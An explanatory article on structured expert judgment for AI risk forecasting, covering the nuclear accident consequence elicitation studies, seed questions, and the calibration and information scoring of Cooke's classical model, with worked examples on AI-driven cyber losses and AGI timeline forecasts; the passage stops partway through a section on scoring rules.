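# Structured Expert Judgment for AI Forecasting and Evaluation When Checking the Answers Is Costly

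## What is structured expert judgment, and why might AI forecasting need it?

Structured expert judgment is a set of documented, repeatable procedures for asking experts how uncertain they are about a quantity, recording their answers as probabilities, and combining those into one estimate. Analysts use it when a decision depends on a number that nobody can measure in time or at an acceptable cost. Its best-known form comes from the risk analysis of nuclear power plants. *Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke and Goossens, 1999) set out this form for the European Commission after a joint European and American study of reactor accidents. The form is distinctive because it also tests the experts on questions whose answers the analyst can look up, and gives those who do well more weight in the final estimate.

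People who assess the risks of AI have to estimate similar quantities, such as how much a given AI model raises yearly losses from cyberattacks. Many victims never report their losses, so the total is uncertain. Even an exact total would not be enough, because the model's effect is the difference between that total and what the losses would have been without the model, which nobody can observe. Losses also change for other reasons in the same year, as defenders patch their systems, criminals change their methods and other models come out.

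According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the answer can't feasibly be calculated directly from the model's scores on hacking tests, because the links between capability and harm are too complex. The paper uses expert judgment instead, citing the nuclear industry as a precedent. But for one ransomware risk model in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), each expert must estimate ten risk factors at five levels of AI capability, which makes 50 best guesses, each with an uncertainty interval and a written rationale. The process has at least two rounds and takes skilled people weeks or months.

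### The basic ideas, with a small example

Experts in such a study give subjective probabilities, which are one person's degrees of belief. An observer can in principle infer them from the bets that person would accept. Cooke and Goossens point out that the theory of rational decision provides no basis for preferring one person's subjective probability to another's, so any basis must come from observations.

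Suppose two experts estimate how much the model raises yearly losses in some country. Expert A gives $20 million, $100 million and $400 million as her 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. This means that, in her view, there is a 5% chance that the rise is below $20 million, a 50% chance that it is below $100 million, and a 95% chance that it is below $400 million. Her 90% interval runs from $20 million to $400 million. Expert B gives $100 million, $150 million and $200 million for the same quantiles.

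Expert B's answer is more informative because he concentrates his probability in a narrower range. Whether his confidence is justified depends on his calibration, which is how well an expert's stated probabilities match what turns out to be true. A study needs both qualities, because an overconfident expert can give narrow ranges that are often wrong, while an overly cautious one can avoid surprises by giving ranges too wide to be useful.

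The rise in losses is the target question, which the study is meant to answer and whose answer the analyst cannot check. To test calibration, the analyst adds seed questions from the experts' field whose answers the analyst knows or soon will. Cooke and Goossens say the usual number is between 10 and 30. With 20 seed questions, an expert whose 90% intervals are well calibrated should have about two misses, where the true answer falls outside the interval. Cooke and Goossens would be alarmed by ten misses but not by three or four. This is consistent with the probabilities. If the questions are independent, a perfectly calibrated expert has four or more misses about 13% of the time, and ten or more about seven times in a million. If Expert A misses two and Expert B misses ten, Expert B's narrow range on the target question looks like overconfidence.

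The seed questions have to come from the experts' field because skill at judging uncertainty seems to depend partly on the subject. Cooke and Goossens describe an experiment in which teachers at a technical institution were better calibrated and more informative than their students on technical questions, but no better on general knowledge.

The analyst then combines the two experts' judgments, usually by averaging their probabilities. (Averaging their dollar figures gives a different answer.) Expert A puts the chance of a rise below $100 million at 50%, and Expert B puts it at 5%. With equal weights, the combined chance is 27.5%. If the experts' answers to the seed questions lead the analyst to give Expert A 90% of the weight, the combined chance is 45.5%. The change in weights alone moves the estimate by 18 percentage points. Cooke and Goossens would use equal weights if nothing better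 were available, but they warn that a single eccentric expert can shift the average a lot and that the combined distribution tends to spread out as the panel grows.

Comparing stated probabilities with later observations is called external validation. In this example, it covers only the experts' answers to the seed questions. Nobody has checked either expert's judgments about the losses themselves, so the analyst has to infer that an expert who judges the seed questions well will also judge the losses well. That inference is safer the more closely the seed questions resemble the questions about losses.

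### Why checking is costly in AI

*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) recalls the psychologist Philip Tetlock's remedy for vague forecasts, which is to tie each one to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. This doesn't work for a forecast that AI will kill everyone, because the answer would come too late to be useful. Meanwhile, the estimates differ widely. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. A panel of AI forecasting systems that Harford cites puts the chance of AI killing something like a billion people by 2050 below 5%. The panel's estimate is lower even though its event is less extreme and its period is longer, so the forecasters clearly disagree, and no result will arrive in time to settle the disagreement.

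Other answers can be obtained, but only with a lot of work. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, studied how much AI is already speeding up AI development at Anthropic. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside the company and concluded in November 2026 that progress there was, very roughly, twice as fast as in earlier years. Outsiders cannot repeat the check, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. The result is also still a judgment with a wide interval, since METR's staff would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update from later that month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe those capabilities as getting harder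 to measure, so such checks are unlikely to become easier.

Some questions could be settled by an experiment that would be unethical to run. To measure how much a model adds to ransomware losses, an experimenter would give it to one group of criminals, withhold it from a matched group and count each group's victims. Researchers could run a laboratory version with volunteers and simulated networks, but it would measure skill in the laboratory, and estimating real firms' financial losses from the results would again require expert judgment.

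The last difficulty is that a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published a forecast that AI able to replace human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) makes this forecast on the condition that no one deliberately slows development by much, but it also calls for such a slowdown. If companies and governments listen, the condition fails and the forecast can't be scored. This problem is inherent in policy questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* separates an ordinary conditional forecast (if one party wins, will the economy shrink?) from the causal question people usually mean by it, whether the victory would cause the shrinkage. Answering the causal question requires comparing what happens if the party wins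 with what happens if it loses, and we can observe only one of these, as with the cyber losses.

### Why the choice of experts matters

Competent forecasters disagree about when very capable AI will arrive, so it matters whom an analyst asks and how she weights their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI specialists at intervals. In spring 2026, the panel's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2050. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that the panel defined AGI as systems that beat a professional in the top tenth at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The institute's June write-up, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, makes the date conditional on AGI arriving before 2100.

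Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, has questions on two milestones, a "weakly general" system and a more demanding "first general AI system". Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces the criteria for the second, which include a two-hour Turing test in which human judges try to identify the machine through text, images and audio. The median forecast for that system was September 2032 when Longterm Wiki copied it in March 2026, and Metaculus's own question list showed October 2032 in late July.

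| Forecaster | Milestone | Estimate | Date of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | AGI: better than a top-tenth professional in 90% of non-physical work, at up to five times the cost | Median 2050, if before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
| Metaculus users | First general AI system | Median October 2032 | July 2026 |
| Metaculus users | First weakly general AI system | Median August 2028 | July 2026 |
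| AI Futures Project | An AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027, if no deliberate slowdown | November 2026 |
| AI Futures Project | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 | November 2026 |

A single date also doesn't show how unsure its source is. At the end of August 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) showed a median of April 2027, with a quarter of the users' probability before January 2026 and a quarter after June 2030.

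Part of the spread in the table comes from differing definitions. A company could hand its research to machines well before machines surpass accountants and lawyers at a tolerable price. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and staff checked, cites a survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. Many readers would take these for the same thing, but the dates are 69 years apart. Some forecasts have no definition at all. Lee singles out the "AGI 2027" prediction in the *State of AI Report 2026*, an investor's annual review, and asks what anyone could score it against a year later.

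Different definitions do not explain all of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organization and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Reactions to METR's November report illustrate this, because the milestone and the evidence were both fixed. Lifland and his coauthors think the superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, accepts their milestone and takes that possibility seriously, but puts its probability under 50%. METR's report also moved Lifland's own median from around 2030 to 2027, so the forecast an analyst gets depends on both whom they ask and when.

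The same episode tested the AI Futures Project's forecasting. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had put less than a 4% chance on AI speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November. The group now reads METR's report as implying that this happened. METR's estimate is itself uncertain, and one surprise isn't enough to show that a forecaster is poorly calibrated, but a few more like it would be.

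Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters (generalists with a record of high accuracy in short-run forecasting tournaments) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. This comparison provides some external validation of the company leaders' forecasts, but it is a weak reason to give them more weight because it covers a single period of fast progress, when anyone habitually optimistic would have done well.

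What to score experts on is also disputed. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI systems manage much shorter tasks in real research than benchmark trends suggest, and that the gap is widening. He bases this on data that OpenAI and Google have released about their internal use of AI. If he is right, seed questions about benchmark scores could favor different experts than seed questions about real work, and the choice of seed questions would then strongly affect the forecast.

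We don't yet know whether weighting AI experts by their results on seed questions would produce better combined estimates than a plain average on targets such as the cyber losses. It is also unclear what evidence would be enough to show this, since the answers to those targets arrive late, are very expensive to get, or never arrive.

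## How did the nuclear accident studies question their experts?

Serious reactor accidents are too rare for anyone to estimate their probability or consequences by counting them, so nuclear regulators had to rely on judgment decades before AI forecasters did. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 founded probabilistic risk assessment, in which analysts break a possible accident into steps, assign each a probability and calculate the overall risk. For NUREG-1150, a 1990 study of severe accidents at five American plants, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) developed a formal process for questioning experts. The experts judged, among other things, how often equipment would fail, how an accident would unfold and how radioactive material would escape.

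In the 1990s the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the European Commission jointly studied what happens to radioactive material released in a nuclear accident: how far the wind carries it, where it settles, how it gets into food and how many people it harms. Each had a computer code to calculate this, MACCS in the United States and COSYMA in Europe, and both codes need many uncertain inputs. In earlier uncertainty analyses, the codes' developers had supplied most of the probability distributions for those inputs. According to *Expert judgement for a probabilistic accident consequence uncertainty analysis* (Goossens, Harper and colleagues, 2000), the two commissions began working together in 1991 to get the distributions from specialists in each field instead. Working together gave them more experts to choose from and made the results easier to accept in both the United States and Europe.

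### The panels and their work

The joint study had eight panels, which faced 1,920 questions between them. The European Commission later ran a ninth panel alone, on countermeasures.

| Panel | Year | Experts | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric dispersion | 1993 | 8 | 77 |
| Deposition | 1993 | 8 | 87 |
| Deposited material and related doses | 1995 | 10 | 505 |
| Food chain: animals | 1995 | 9 | 80 |
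| Food chain: plants and soil | 1995 | 6 | 244 |
| Internal dosimetry (doses from material inside the body) | 1996 | 9 | 332 |
| Early health effects | 1996 | 10 | 489 |
| Late health effects | 1996 | 10 | 106 |

The project staff drew up a long list of candidates from the literature and from nominations. Selection committees in Europe and the United States then read their CVs and looked for reputation, publications, familiarity with uncertainty, diverse backgrounds, a balance of viewpoints and time to do the work. The project paid the experts. For later studies, Cooke and Goossens recommend asking each candidate to name others until no new names come up. They suggest about eight experts per panel, and at least four.

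Each panel first met for training, typically for two days. The staff explained the codes, taught the experts to express uncertainty as quantiles, and went through the draft questions with them, changing some. The experts then had 6 to 10 weeks to prepare their answers, using whatever models and data they liked, and to write a rationale for them. Five of the eight panels met a second time so that the experts could explain their approaches to one another without revealing their numbers. Finally, each expert met with two interviewers, a specialist in probability and a specialist in the subject, and settled the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for each question.

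An expert on early health effects who answered all 489 questions gave 1,467 numbers, three for each question. Cooke and Goossens say an individual session normally lasts two to three hours. Three hours would allow about 22 seconds per question, so the experts must have done most of their thinking in the weeks before.

The experts' written rationales help explain why they agreed or disagreed. On late health effects, their median cancer risks were close for most organs because they all relied on the latest data on survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan. Their 5% and 95% quantiles varied much more because they estimated the extremes from those data in different ways. The agreement on medians is weaker evidence than ten independent opinions would be, because an error in the survivor data would have misled the whole panel.

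Cooke and Goossens turned this experience into a protocol of 15 steps, nine of which come before the interviews. The analysts set out the conditions that the models assume, identify the uncertain inputs that matter, decide what to ask about them and find seed questions. They then identify candidate experts, select the panel, write the question document, test it on one or two people, preferably from outside the panel, and train the experts. After the interviews, the analysts combine the answers, check how far the result depends on any one expert or seed question, give the experts their scores, convert the answers into model inputs where necessary, and document everything.

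### Questions about measurable quantities

The experts answered questions only about quantities that somebody could, in principle, measure. The measurement could be too expensive, too slow or immoral to carry out, but it had to be physically possible, and the experts predicted its result. By this standard, experts could predict the result of the ransomware experiment from the previous section, which is physically possible even though nobody should run it.

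The rule makes it more likely that all the experts are answering the same question. The experts also don't have to believe in the codes, because, as Goossens and colleagues stress, they can reject a code's model and still estimate what an instrument would measure. Answers about physical quantities are also useful to people who run other codes.

A well-formed question in this protocol states the conditions the expert should take as given, the quantity to predict, and the relevant factors that remain unknown. Cooke and Goossens give the example of a question that sets cloud cover at five-eighths of the sky. An expert may object that high and low clouds let through very different amounts of sunlight. The analyst should answer that cloud height is one of the unknowns, so the expert's distribution has to account for both kinds and how likely each is.

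Nobody can observe a probability, so questions about probabilities need special care. Asking experts how uncertain they are about the probability that a pump fails can cause confusion about what "probability" means. Cooke and Goossens would instead ask the expert to imagine a million pumps of a given type and power rating and estimate how many would fail within 1,000 hours of continuous service. Dividing the answers by a million gives a distribution for the failure rate.

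### From plume spread to code inputs

Some code inputs are measurable, such as the speed at which a contaminant settles on grass, and the interviewers could ask about those directly. Others exist only inside a formula. For the sideways spread of a radioactive plume, the model uses

σ(x) = a · x^b

where x is the distance downwind, σ is the spread at that distance, and a and b are numbers that modelers have fitted to field experiments. The formula doesn't follow from any physical law. Even the unit of a depends on b, so experts have no feel for what a should be.

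As a hypothetical example of the difficulty, suppose the spread is 100 meters at a distance of 1 kilometer and 700 meters at 10 kilometers. With distances in meters, b is then about 0.85 and a is about 0.29. If the spread at 10 kilometers were 500 meters instead, b would be about 0.70 and a would be 0.80, nearly three times as large, even though the spread at 1 kilometer is the same. Someone who has measured plumes for years can judge which spread is more plausible at 10 kilometers, but not which value of a is.

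The interviewers therefore asked for the spread at several distances, and the analysts worked back to a and b. This is harder than in the example because each expert gives a distribution at each distance instead of a single figure. The code must also draw a and b as a pair. In the example, a rises when b falls, so drawing them independently would generate plumes that no expert believes in.

The general problem is called probabilistic inversion. The analyst looks for a joint distribution of a and b that, when put through the formula, reproduces the panel's distributions for the spread as closely as possible. One way is to generate thousands of candidate pairs and calculate the spread each implies at every distance. The analyst then adjusts the weights on the pairs until, at each distance, 5% of the weight lies below the panel's 5% quantile, half below its median, and 95% below its 95% quantile.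 Sometimes no set of weights does this, which means the formula cannot reproduce what the experts believe. Cooke and Goossens describe such problems as mathematically hard and the methods of 1999 as still under development. They advise analysts to test the conversion before settling on the questions.

The same difficulty arose with radioactive material moving down through soil. The model divides the soil into five layers and needs the rates of transfer between them, which nobody can measure directly. The experts instead estimated how long half of the material would take to pass below each layer.

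### Dependence between answers

An expert who is wrong about one quantity may be wrong about a related one in the same direction. Cooke and Goossens mention how long cesium stays in the bodies of dairy cows and of beef cattle. If it stays longer than expected in dairy cows, it probably does in beef cattle too. Ignoring this dependence can badly understate the chance of an extreme result. The probability that two quantities both exceed their 95% quantiles is 0.25% if they are independent, but 5% if they always rise and fall together.

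Even trained statisticians find it difficult to state a correlation directly, so the interviewers asked a simpler question: if the value for dairy cows is above your median, how likely is it that the value for beef cattle is also above your median? An answer of 50% means that knowing whether one value is high doesn't help the expert predict whether the other is. An answer near 100% means that the two almost always fall on the same side of their medians, and an answer below 50% means that they tend to fall on opposite sides. The analysts then converted the answer into a correlation between the ranks of the two quantities, adding as little information as possible. According to Cooke and Goossens, experts quickly became comfortable with this approach.

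Averaging the answers takes an extra step because each expert has different medians, so "above the median" describes a different event for each expert. The analysts first work out each expert's probability that both quantities exceed the panel's combined medians. Those probabilities refer to the same event, so they can be averaged.

A different approach works better when a quantity depends on which of several conditions holds. For example, the corrosion rate of an underground pipe depends on the soil type, which may itself be unknown. The interviewer then asks for the probability of each soil type and a separate distribution of corrosion rates for each.

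### Equal weights in the published distributions

Goossens and colleagues report that the study's published input distributions give every expert on a panel the same weight, even though Cooke's name is closely tied to scoring experts. They did this for "programmatic reasons" that they don't explain further, not because they thought equal weights were the most accurate choice.

Weighting the experts equally made many of the combined distributions wide. Five experts estimated the fraction of strontium that plants could not take up after one year, and their quantiles ranged from 0.01 to 0.5. Their medians were so far apart that the combined interval was much wider than a typical expert's own. For leukemia deaths after a radiation dose, the medians were close together, but two experts' very low 5% quantiles pulled down the lower end of the combined interval.

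A wide distribution may still be the right one. The experts on late health effects gave a combined estimate of 10.2 cancer deaths per 100 people for each gray (the unit of absorbed radiation dose) when a high dose is received quickly, with a 90% interval from 3.5 to 28.5. Best estimates from four other sources ranged from 5.0 to 12.1. That range is far narrower than the experts' interval, but Cooke and Goossens caution that a spread of best estimates isn't an assessment of uncertainty.

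### What the seed questions showed

The project had also developed seed questions. For late health effects, the answers were to come from a follow-up of Hiroshima and Nagasaki survivors due in 2001, so nobody could score that panel when Cooke and Goossens published their guide in 1999. They don't name the experiments behind the other panels' seed questions, but they thank Britain's National Radiological Protection Board, the Forschungszentrum Karlsruhe in Germany and the Energy Centrum Netherlands for helping to develop the questions. In general, they recommend basing seed questions on unpublished measurements, such as those made at shorter distances or over shorter times than the ones of interest. They also advise against telling experts during the interview where the data come from, because in a small field most people know the current experiments.

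Cooke and Goossens calculated the results the study would have had with performance weights, which depend on how well calibrated and how informative each expert is on the seed questions. They treat dry and wet deposition separately. Their summary does not cover the panel on deposited material and related doses, which had the most questions of any panel.

| Subject | Seed questions | Calibration: performance weights | Calibration: equal weights | Information: performance weights | Information: equal weights |
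|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersion | 23 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| Dry deposition | 14 | 0.52 | 0.001 | 1.44 | 1.10 |
| Wet deposition | 19 | 0.25 | 0.001 | 1.12 | 0.79 |
| Animals | 8 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 2.70 | 1.78 |
| Plants and soil | 31 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Internal dosimetry | 55 | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Early health effects | 15 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

The calibration score is the probability, if the stated quantiles were right, of a mismatch with the true answers at least as large as the one observed. It ranges from 0 to 1, and higher is better. A higher information score means a more concentrated distribution. Readers can compare the two weightings within a row, but not calibration scores between rows, because a panel with more seed questions faces a harder test.

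Performance weights gave the better calibration score in six of the seven rows and tied in the other, and they were more informative in all seven. The comparison isn't fair, though, because the same seed questions were used both to set the weights and to score the result, and the procedure also chooses the cut-off for excluding experts that gives the best combined score. A fair test would score the combination on questions not used to set the weights.

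The numbers of experts and questions are also small. The scores cover only four of the six experts on plants and soil and seven of the ten on early health effects. One expert on animals answered only six of the eight seed questions, and Cooke and Goossens recommend at least ten.

For dry deposition and for animals, the procedure gave all the weight to one expert in each case. When Cooke and Goossens removed that expert, the calibration score for animals fell only from 0.75 to 0.64, but the score for dry deposition fell from 0.52 to 0.05. Even 0.05 was better than the score for equal weights, but a regulator might reasonably hesitate to base a safety analysis on a single expert whose removal would change the result so much.

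Combining the experts' distributions improved calibration in the early health panel. All seven scored experts had a calibration score of 0.0001, but a plain average of their distributions scored 0.07 and a performance-weighted combination scored 0.23. Both combinations covered more of the true answers because they were wider, which also made them less informative than any single expert.

No choice of weights helped the panel on plants and soil. On one seed question, the measured value was 0.41 and all four experts' 90% intervals lay entirely above it. Cooke and Goossens considered whether using 31 questions had made the test too severe. When they rescored the panel as if it had answered only ten, performance weights still scored just 0.04 and equal weights 0.01. They concluded that the seed questions did not establish the desired confidence in the panel's results.

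This is probably the most useful result in the table, because it doesn't depend on which weights are better. Without seed questions, the soil panel's distributions would have looked as trustworthy as the other panels'. Cooke and Goossens think equal weights would have been defensible for dispersion, animals and internal dosimetry, where they did not do dramatically worse, but they advise analysts who choose equal weights to check how well the combination performs.

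### What the American regulator recommends now

The NRC has since relied more on procedure than on scores. Its *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities*, published in November 2024 as NUREG-2255, is for staff in fields that have no rules of their own. It builds on a process that a committee of specialists designed for earthquake hazard studies. The aim is a distribution that represents the range of views in the whole technical community. The experts must agree that the final distribution does this fairly, but they do not have to agree on an answer.

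Panel members called technical integrators first combine the experts' judgments into a draft distribution and check how much the outlying views affect it. The experts and peer reviewers then question the draft at a workshop, and the integrators revise it. The integrators must preserve every individual judgment and explain how they treated outliers. When the judgments are too far apart to represent with one distribution, the report should give each main view separately so that analysts can test the consequences of each.

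The guidance reviews research on averaging and its alternatives, some of it favorable to equal weights and some not, and leaves each project to choose how to combine its experts' judgments. It also includes warnings from the NRC's own pilot projects. In one, on electrical faults caused by fires, the panel spent most of its time on how often such faults occur. To estimate how long the faults last, it averaged the experts' figures into single values, and the peer reviewers expected the result to understate the uncertainty. Fitting a standard curve to the judgments may also have hidden cases in which the evidence supported two competing models.

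The NRC also wants more openness between experts than the joint study allowed. Its experts present and defend their estimates to one another at a workshop, and the final report names the experts. In the joint study, the experts shared their methods but not their numbers, and the published answers were anonymous. Open debate can expose a bad assumption, but it also gives forceful people more influence. The NRC tries to limit this by having experts take turns and using a facilitator.

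The deeper difference is about how to show that a judgment is good. The NRC accepts that good judgments are well calibrated, but it reasons that nobody can demonstrate this when the true value is unknown, so a sound process has to serve as the evidence instead. The soil panel is a good argument against relying on process alone. Its experts went through careful selection, training, written rationales and individual interviews, yet the ones whom Cooke and Goossens scored did very badly on the seed questions, a failure the paperwork hadn't revealed. The panel did skip the second joint meeting, but so did the panel on animals, whose combined judgments scored well. The NRC mentions performance scores as one possible basis for weighting experts, alongside credentials and social persuasion, and lists guidance on weighting as future work.

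## How do answers to seed questions become weights?

The best-known rule for weighting experts by their results is Roger Cooke's classical model. The analyst gives each expert a calibration score and an information score on the seed questions, multiplies the two, and makes the expert's weight proportional to the product. Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight. *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke, 2016) gives the formulas and the proofs behind them.

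### The calibration score

An expert who states 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles divides the possible answers to a question into four intervals: below the 5% quantile, from there to the median, from the median to the 95% quantile, and above it. If the expert's probabilities are right, the true answers fall into these intervals with probabilities

p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)

Once the analyst has the true answers to N seed questions, she counts how many fell into each interval and divides by N. The result is a set of observed shares, s = (s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄). She then measures how far the observed shares are from the expected ones:

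I(s, p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

Statisticians call this quantity relative information, or the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the shares match and grows as they differ more. An empty interval adds nothing to the sum.

Multiplying by 2N gives the test statistic. If the expert's probabilities are right and the questions are independent, then for large N this statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution. The distribution has three degrees of freedom because the four shares must add up to one. The calibration score is the probability that a variable with this distribution is at least as large as the observed statistic.

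Take the two experts on cyber losses from the first section, and suppose this time that each answers ten seed questions. No true answer falls outside Expert A's 90% intervals, and the answers split evenly around her medians, so her counts are (0, 5, 5, 0). Her statistic is

2 × 10 × (0.5 ln(0.5/0.45) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.45)) = 2.11

A chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom is at least this large about 55% of the time, so her calibration score is 0.55. Expert B has counts of (2, 3, 2, 3), so half the true answers fall outside his intervals. His statistic is 10.6 and his score is about 0.014.

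Expert A had no misses, but she doesn't get the top score because a well-calibrated expert should miss about one question in ten. Hanea and Nane (2021) note in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* that the highest possible score with ten questions is 0.83, for counts of (1, 4, 4, 1), and that a score of 1 takes at least 20 questions. Ten questions are too few to tell whether Expert A is overcautious or lucky. If she still had no misses after 40 questions, with the answers still evenly split, her score would be 0.04.

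### The information score

The second score measures how concentrated the expert's distributions are compared with a background distribution. The analyst chooses the background distribution, which is the same for every expert. It is usually uniform, so every value in a range is equally likely. Hanea and Nane's rule of thumb is to use a logarithmic scale instead when the experts' answers to a question span more than four orders of magnitude.

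To set the range, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's quantiles and, for a seed question, the true answer. She then extends it at each end, usually by 10% of its width, which is why practitioners call this the 10% overshoot rule. Within the range, she spreads each expert's probability evenly between neighboring quantiles, because this assumes as little as possible beyond what the expert said.

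If r₁ to r₄ are the shares of the range that the expert's four intervals take up, the information score for one question is

0.05 ln(0.05/r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r₄)

This is the same relative information formula, applied here to compare the expert's distribution with the background. The expert's overall information score is its average over the seed questions.

On the target question in the cyber example, Expert A's quantiles for the rise in losses were 20, 100 and 400 million dollars, and Expert B's were 100, 150 and 200 million. The smallest interval containing all six runs from 20 to 400. Extending it at each end by 10 percent of its width, or 38, gives a range of −18 to 438. (A negative figure would mean that the model reduced losses.) Expert A's quantiles divide this 456-unit range into intervals of 38, 80, 300 and 38, which gives her an information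 score of 0.20. Expert B's divide it into intervals of 118, 50, 50 and 238, which gives him a score of 1.07.

A high score doesn't always mean a narrow 90% interval. Hanea and Nane compare one expert who gives 40%, 50% and 60% for a percentage with another who gives 15%, 17% and 75%. The second expert's 90% interval is three times as wide, but both score about 1.15 because the second puts 45% of the probability between 15% and 17%.

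The overshoot also affects how the experts' information scores compare. If the analyst had extended the range by 100% of its width instead of 10%, Expert A would have scored 0.89 on the cyber question and Expert B 1.88, about twice as much instead of five times. An extreme quantile from another expert has a similar effect, because it widens the range used to score everyone. Analysts therefore can't compare information scores exactly between studies.

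### From scores to weights

Suppose the experts' information scores, averaged over the ten seed questions, are 1 for Expert A and 2 for Expert B.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in the four intervals | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 2, 3, 2, 3 |
| Test statistic | 2.11 | 10.6 |
| Calibration score | 0.55 | 0.014 |
| Information score | 1 | 2 |
| Product | 0.55 | 0.028 |
| Weight | 95% | 5% |

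The analyst then averages the two distributions using these weights. This gives a 48% chance that the rise in losses is below $100 million, compared with 27.5% under equal weights. The combined median is $112 million instead of $143 million.

Expert B is twice as informative as Expert A but gets a twentieth of her weight, because calibration scores differ much more than information scores. Her calibration score is 39 times his, so he would need an information score of about 39 to match her weight. Halving the width of all his ranges adds only about 0.6 to his information score, so he would have to halve them about 60 times. Long before that, almost every true answer would fall outside his ranges.

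Cooke and Goossens use the example of a coin that lands heads six times in ten tosses to show how quickly evidence can separate two forecasters. The probability of six or more heads is about 0.0001 if the chance of heads is one in ten, as one forecaster said, and 0.38 if it is one half, as the other said. In Cooke and Goossens' experience, with 20 seed questions and five experts, calibration scores typically range over four orders of magnitude, while information scores seldom differ by more than a factor of three. Cooke wanted this imbalance because it stops experts from making up for poor calibration with narrow ranges. Information matters mainly between experts with similar calibration scores.

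The weights in the table are global weights, which are the same for every question. Cooke also defines item weights, which replace the expert's average information score with their score on the question at hand. On the cyber losses, Expert A scores 0.20 and Expert B scores 1.07, so Expert A's weight falls to 88%. Experts can therefore reduce their own influence on a question they know little about by giving a wide range. This works only if they can tell when they know less, and Cooke says that anecdotal evidence suggests they get better at it with training. Another risk is that Expert B's narrow range raises his weight whether it reflects knowledge of ransomware or more of the overconfidence he showed on the seed questions.

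### The cut-off

Cooke's theory requires a cut-off but doesn't specify where it should be, so the analyst usually tries every possible one. She first combines all the experts' answers and scores the combination on the seed questions as if it were another expert. She then drops the expert with the lowest calibration score, recalculates the weights and scores the new combination, repeating this until only the best-calibrated expert is left. She keeps the combination with the highest product of calibration and information. Another option is a fixed cut-off, typically 5% (Rongen, Nane and colleagues, 2025, *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment*). This would exclude most experts. Among 322 who took part in studies before 2006, Hanea and Nane found that 73% had calibration scores below 0.05.

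Cooke rejects searching directly for the weights that give the combination the best score, because an expert's influence shouldn't look haphazard and because this approach could encourage experts to distort their answers. He reports that on real data such weights generally don't reflect how well the individual experts did. A well-calibrated expert might get less weight than a poorly calibrated one whose errors happened to cancel out someone else's.

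Experts with zero weight can still affect the result. Hanea and Nane describe a study of sea-level rise from melting ice sheets in which the best combination gave weight to only two experts. Removing either of them barely changed the combination's calibration score, but removing a third expert, who had no weight, lowered it from 0.7 to 0.3. Every expert's quantiles help set the range for each question, so removing that expert changed the other experts' distributions.

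The procedure can also miss the best combination. In a defense study, three experts tied for the highest calibration score possible with 13 seed questions. Since the cut-off depends only on calibration, the analyst had to keep all three or none, and together they scored worse than they did individually. Leaving one of them out of the panel restored the score. Hanea and Nane suspect that correlation between the experts' answers caused the drop, but they don't yet know what kind of correlation does this.

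### Why honest answers pay in the long run

If experts know how the analyst will score them, they may try to improve their scores by reporting something other than what they believe. Whether this works depends on the scoring rule. Suppose an expert believes there is a 60% chance that ransomware losses will rise next year, a 30% chance that they will stay about the same and a 10% chance that they will fall. Under what Cooke calls the direct rule, her score is the probability she gave to whatever happens. If she reports her true beliefs, her expected score is

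0.6 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.46

If she claims to be certain that losses will rise, she scores 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, so her expected score is 0.60, which is higher than if she reported her actual belief.

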